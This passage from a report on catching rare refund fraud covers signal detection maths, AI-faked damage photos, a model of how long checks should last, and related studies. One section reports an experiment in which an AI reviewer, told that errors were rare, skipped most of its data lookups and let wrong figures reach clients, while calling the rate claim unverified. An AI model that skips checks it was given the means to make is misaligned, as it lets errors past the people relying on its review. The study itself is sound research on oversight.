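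Nobody knows how common these fakes are. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* found no credible data for the United States. The known cases also make fakes look easier to spot than they are, because they are the ones somebody noticed. Tannen's staff may have paid other claims backed by better fake pictures, and Happy Returns' inspectors may have passed better copies.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 17 people with experience handling refunds for merchants and 13 with experience at shopping platforms. The interviews focused on "refund-only" claims, in which the customer keeps the item, so nobody else can inspect it. Interviewees described fake defects realistic enough to deceive people who judge by eye. Merchants asked for videos from several angles, but customers often refused, and proving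 a fraud could cost more than the product was worth. Merchants may have no way to establish what condition perishable goods were in. The study can't show how often people are fooled, because it didn't measure anyone's accuracy and it recruited people who had dealt with refund fraud.

Sellers may also lack the evidence they need to appeal. A lawyer in Xiao's report says that platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which can destroy the original data that might expose a fake. The clothes seller who noticed the sawtooth cut refused the refund, but the platform paid it anyway.

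In signal detection terms, better fakes lower sensitivity (d′) by moving the curve for bad requests towards the curve for good ones. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 misses 16% of bad requests and wrongly stops 16% of good ones. If better fakes halve d′ to 1 and the reviewer still stops 16% of good requests, the miss rate rises to 50%, whether bad requests make up 2% of the queue or half of it.

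Cheap fakes might also make fraud more common. Practical Ecommerce notes that a fraudster can make several versions of a picture and send them to different shops at little extra cost. Higher prevalence might make approvers more suspicious, but it would not help them tell a real tear from a generated one.

The filter would also perform worse if it relied on the photographs. If it flagged 50% instead of 80% of the 200 bad requests in the example, and still flagged 4% of the good ones, prevalence in the flagged group would fall from 29% to 20%. Bad requests in the unflagged group would rise from 40 to 100, but would still make up only about 1% of that group.

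Happy Returns is less vulnerable to this kind of fraud because its staff can handle the item. An approver who signs off on an agent's refund usually has only the file. For expensive goods, the company could require the customer to send the item back before paying the refund. For cheap or perishable goods, shipping and inspection may cost more than the refund, so approvers would have to rely more on facts that the customer can't easily fake, such as the shop's own record of earlier claims.

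## A refund queue worked through, and how far the cases carry over

An approver who lets most bad requests through may be making the fewest mistakes possible. In the imagined queue of 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, the best criterion depends on what each kind of error costs as well as on prevalence:

c = ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

Here p is the prevalence. If the two errors cost the same, the cost fraction drops out, which leaves Landy's simpler formula. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the results are:

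| Cost of a miss, compared with a wrongful refusal | Best criterion (c) | Bad requests caught | Honest customers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 2.29 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| The same | 1.95 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 5 times as much | 1.14 | 9 | 16 |
| 20 times as much | 0.45 | 14 | 72 |
| 49 times as much | 0 | 17 | 155 |

When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reviewer makes about 18 mistakes. Approving all 1,000 requests unread would produce 20, so reading them all prevents only about two. An employer who rewards approvers for accuracy alone encourages them to let most of the fraud through.

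If a miss costs 20 times as much as a wrongful refusal, the best reviewer makes more than four times as many mistakes as one who treats all errors alike, but those mistakes cost less in total, equivalent to about 190 wrongful refusals instead of about 330. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, stress that a strategy can be optimal only for a particular goal. We therefore can't judge whether an approver's criterion is too high without knowing what the errors cost the shop.

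The cost of a miss also varies from one request to the next. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the shop $20 in staff time and lost goodwill. Paying a fraudulent $20 claim then costs the same, and paying a fraudulent $400 claim costs 20 times as much. The approver should want strong evidence of fraud before refusing the small claim and much less before refusing the large one. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) points out that research has mostly studied ambiguous evidence and variable payoffs separately, but a refund decision involves both. If a shop's honest customers leave for good after one refusal, a miss may even cost it less than a wrongful refusal.

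If better fakes halved the reviewer's d′ to 1, and a miss cost the same as refusing an honest customer, the best policy would be to approve practically everything. If a miss cost 20 times as much, the reviewer would catch only 7 bad requests and refuse 80 honest customers.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards can reduce the low-prevalence effect, at least in visual search. A shop that paid its approvers a bonus for each fraud caught would also need to penalise wrongful refusals, or the approvers would have a reason to refuse too many people.

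### How long a check is worth

These figures leave out the time it takes to read a file. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of how long a person should spend checking work that an AI has drafted. It borrows a rule from research on search for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V ÷ κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. The first minute of a check is the most productive, because a draft that has already survived a long check is probably sound.

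Suppose that a fault costs M minutes of work if the checker misses it and R minutes if the checker catches it. At the start of a check, the chance of finding a fault in the next minute is roughly the prevalence divided by κ, and each fault found saves M − R minutes. Checking is worth the time only if the expected saving exceeds the minute spent, which gives a break-even point:

break-even prevalence = κ ÷ (M − R)

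Above that point, the best length for a check is

best checking time = κ × ln(prevalence ÷ break-even prevalence)

If a refund approver needs 2 minutes on average to find what is wrong with a bad request, and a miss leads to 120 minutes of work while a catch leads to 10, checking saves time only when more than 1.8% of requests are bad.

| Prevalence | Best check | Bad requests found | Bad requests paid, per 1,000 |
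|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0% | 10 |
| 2% | 11 seconds | 9% | 18 |
| 10% | 3.4 minutes | 82% | 18 |

When 2% of requests are bad, the best check is hardly worth making. Checking a thousand requests would take over three hours, for a net saving of about nine minutes compared with paying them all unread.

The approver pays the same number of bad requests whether the fraud rate is 2% or 10%, because they stop checking once the remaining risk falls to the break-even point. Lijo concludes that a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through, until it is good enough that nobody should check it. Likewise, a shop that cut fraud from 10% to 2% would save its approvers a lot of time, but would pay as many bad requests as before if they stopped checking at the break-even point.

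Making faults easier to find would help more. If a clearer file cut the average time to find a fault from two minutes to one, the best check at 2% prevalence would last 47 seconds, and the reviewer would find 11 of the 20 bad requests instead of 2. Hossain and colleagues sped up decisions with a display that spelled out the combined effect of an agent's actions, although the true saving could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 11 seconds.

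Approvers can also be wrong about the prevalence. If a gang raised the share of bad requests from 2% to 10% and nobody noticed, approvers would still check each request for 11 seconds and would pay 91 bad requests per 1,000 instead of 18.

These results depend on the model's assumptions, and the costs in the example are invented. Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one fault that matters, that the checker searches steadily and decides in advance how long to look, and that there are no false alarms. The last assumption is the least realistic for refunds. The logarithmic rule fails with other patterns of search, but people who underestimate the error rate still never check more than people who know it.

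The model also assumes checkers care about the full cost of a miss. An approver who has a quota and loses nothing when the shop pays a fraudster has reason to spend even less than 11 seconds.

### An AI reviewer that skipped its checks

An AI approver might decide that rare errors are not worth looking for, even though it wouldn't get bored. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, which reviewed short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and the reviewer could look up the correct data with a tool. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

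In the main comparison, 30% of 40 briefs contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer checked about seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the briefs, about three quarters of those with an error, went out with a wrong figure.

The reviewing model corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it had looked up data that exposed the error, so the misses came from not looking up the data. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing.

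True information about rarity could have a similar effect. When the instructions correctly gave an error rate of 2%, the reviewer looked nothing up in three quarters of its reviews. When the rate was 10% or higher, it checked every figure. This resembles the low-prevalence effect but has a different cause, because the model read the rate in its instructions and did the arithmetic. Each review was a separate session, so it didn't learn from a long run of sound briefs. Lijo says the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

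A shop that replaced its human approver with an AI should therefore decide how much the AI checks, rather than leave that to the AI. If the instructions said that 98% of customers are honest and put a price on each lookup, the AI might approve most refunds without opening the order history. The shop could instead require the AI to open the order history, delivery record and payment details for every request, which should cost far less than having a person do so. The shop should also leave out of the instructions any claim about reliability that the refund agent or a customer could have influenced.

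An automated approver can still catch bad requests when they are rare, though. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, even though each session contained only one. Lijo's experiment covers one model with explicit costs, and the errors in it were easy to expose with the right data. By contrast, a false claim that a parcel never arrived may leave nothing for a person or an AI to look up.

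### The missing experiment

No study appears to have varied the share of bad cases among refunds, insurance claims or payments and measured how many the reviewers missed, though several come close in one respect.

The nearest study involving money is about counterfeit cash. Van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2021), in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, showed 422 people in the Netherlands pictures of euro notes for one second each. Before each of three blocks, the researchers told them that a third, half or two thirds of the notes would be counterfeit, although the true share was always half. People detected counterfeits better when they expected more of them. So did 66 students who could look for as long as they liked.

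Approvers might therefore miss more fraud just because a manager says that nearly all customers are honest. But van der Horst and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people's errors depended on how common targets really were, not on what the researchers had told them, perhaps because they didn't believe the researchers. Neither result shows what happens at 2%, since the lowest share of counterfeits announced for the banknotes was a third. Only about 0.003% of euro notes in circulation are counterfeit, and people mention this rarity as a reason for not checking.

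Weatherford and colleagues did vary the share of bad cases in their experiments on fake identity cards. People made more errors on whichever kind of card was rarer, whether 20% of the cards were fake or 20% were genuine. The researchers think fakes make up less than 1% of cards at real checkpoints and that their experiment probably understates the errors there.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) found no low-prevalence effect with written security alerts. Half of the alerts were real threats for one group and 14% for the other, and nobody received feedback during the main task. The typical participant caught about 85% of the threats in both groups. When threats were rarer, people took about 40% longer, and only a third of the alerts they escalated were real threats, compared with 80% in the other group. That drop is mostly due to there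 being fewer real threats to find, because the two groups judged nearly the same share of alerts correctly (75% and 76%).

This may not be independent evidence. The task used the same "impossible travel" alerts as Roden's experiment, and both analyses covered 51 people, so the two analyses may describe the same sessions with some alerts reclassified. The paper suggests it found no effect because threats may need to be much rarer than 14% before people miss more of them. It also describes an older study in which people trained on alerts containing either 52% or 12% threats, then judged a set containing 32%. Those who had trained with more threats caught more and raised fewer false alarms.

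In *Please be Honest and Provide Evidence* (Leal, Vrij and colleagues, 2016), 96 people each submitted an online insurance claim for stolen goods. Those who first read out a promise to be truthful were more honest, while asking for proof of ownership made no detectable difference. A shop could use such a promise to reduce fraud, but the study didn't test whether anyone could spot the false claims.

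Studies of people who approve an AI agent's work used the right kind of task but did not vary prevalence. Hossain and colleagues expect habitual approval to become the main risk when bad requests are rare, and they call for studies that vary how common bad requests are. Yu and colleagues observed real reviews of agents' code, in which requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% as reviewers gained experience, but they could not control how much of the code was bad.

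One reason for the gap may be the time such a study would take. If a refund file takes a minute to read, a participant would need almost 17 hours to get through 1,000 files and would meet only 20 bad ones. A company with a working queue could run the study more easily, because its approvers already read the files. It could add fake bad requests at different rates for different approvers and compare the shares they miss.

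### How the cases compare

The table compares the main cases with a refund queue. "Simulated" means researchers made or chose the bad items, so nobody was trying to cheat the reviewers.

| Case | Share of bad items | Material | Feedback | Adversary | Is reviewing the main task? | Did anyone vary prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage experiment of 2005 | 50%, 10% or 1% | Pictures | After each answer | None | Yes | Yes |
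| Mammograms in Boston | About 1%, or 50% | X-ray images | Late or none | None | Yes | Yes, but the setting changed too |
| Fake identity cards (Weatherford and colleagues) | 10% to 90% | Photographs of faces | Always, after errors or never | Simulated | Yes | Yes |
| Emails (Sawyer and Hancock) | 20%, 5% or 1% | Written | A pass mark in practice | Simulated | Partly | Yes |
| Security alerts (*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*) | 50% or 14% | Written | In training only | Simulated | Yes | Yes |
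| Ethics proposals (Levari and colleagues) | A third, falling to 4% | Written | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Blood cells (Epping and colleagues) | 20% | Pictures | On test items only | None | Yes | In the test items only |
| Galaxies (Pesenti and colleagues) | 10%, 50% or 90% | Pictures | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent's commands (Anthropic) | One per session | Written | None | Simulated | No | No |
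| Flagged returns (Happy Returns) | 10% to 18% confirmed | Goods and photographs | Unknown | Real | Yes | No |
| **Refund queue** | 2% in the example | Text, photographs and records | Quick complaints, late or no news of fraud | Real | Usually | No |

No case matches the refund queue in every column. The flagged returns are the only case with real fraudsters, but nobody varied the prevalence there. In the cases where researchers varied prevalence, no reviewer faced an opponent who was learning what gets approved.

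When fraud is rare, most objections fall on honest customers. That result carries over firmly because the arithmetic applies to any reviewer who raises more than a few false alarms. The finding that people approve more bad requests when the proposal leaves out the important facts also carries over well, since it is based on proposals written by AI agents.

Experiments on feedback provide fairly strong evidence that approvers who hear about their wrongful refusals will refuse less often when fraud is rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in this shift between professionals and novices, or between tasks with and without time limits. They warn that experiments with feedback after every answer may overstate the effect in workplaces where feedback is rare. The size of the shift in a refund queue is therefore hard to predict.

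There is only weak evidence that rarity alone, without feedback, makes people miss more bad requests in written files. Experiments with emails and security alerts gave conflicting results, and those with ethics proposals and galaxies suggest the opposite problem, too many objections.

It is also uncertain whether early quitting explains missed bad refund requests, because people took longer over emails and security alerts when attacks were rare. Test items and second reviewers probably change how many bad requests get through, although most experiments on them used pictures.

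The specific miss rates don't carry over to a refund queue, because they depend on how hard the targets were to recognize and what else people were doing. Mackworth's half-hour limit on a watch and the findings about which shapes attract attention don't carry over either, because they come from tasks very unlike reading a refund file.
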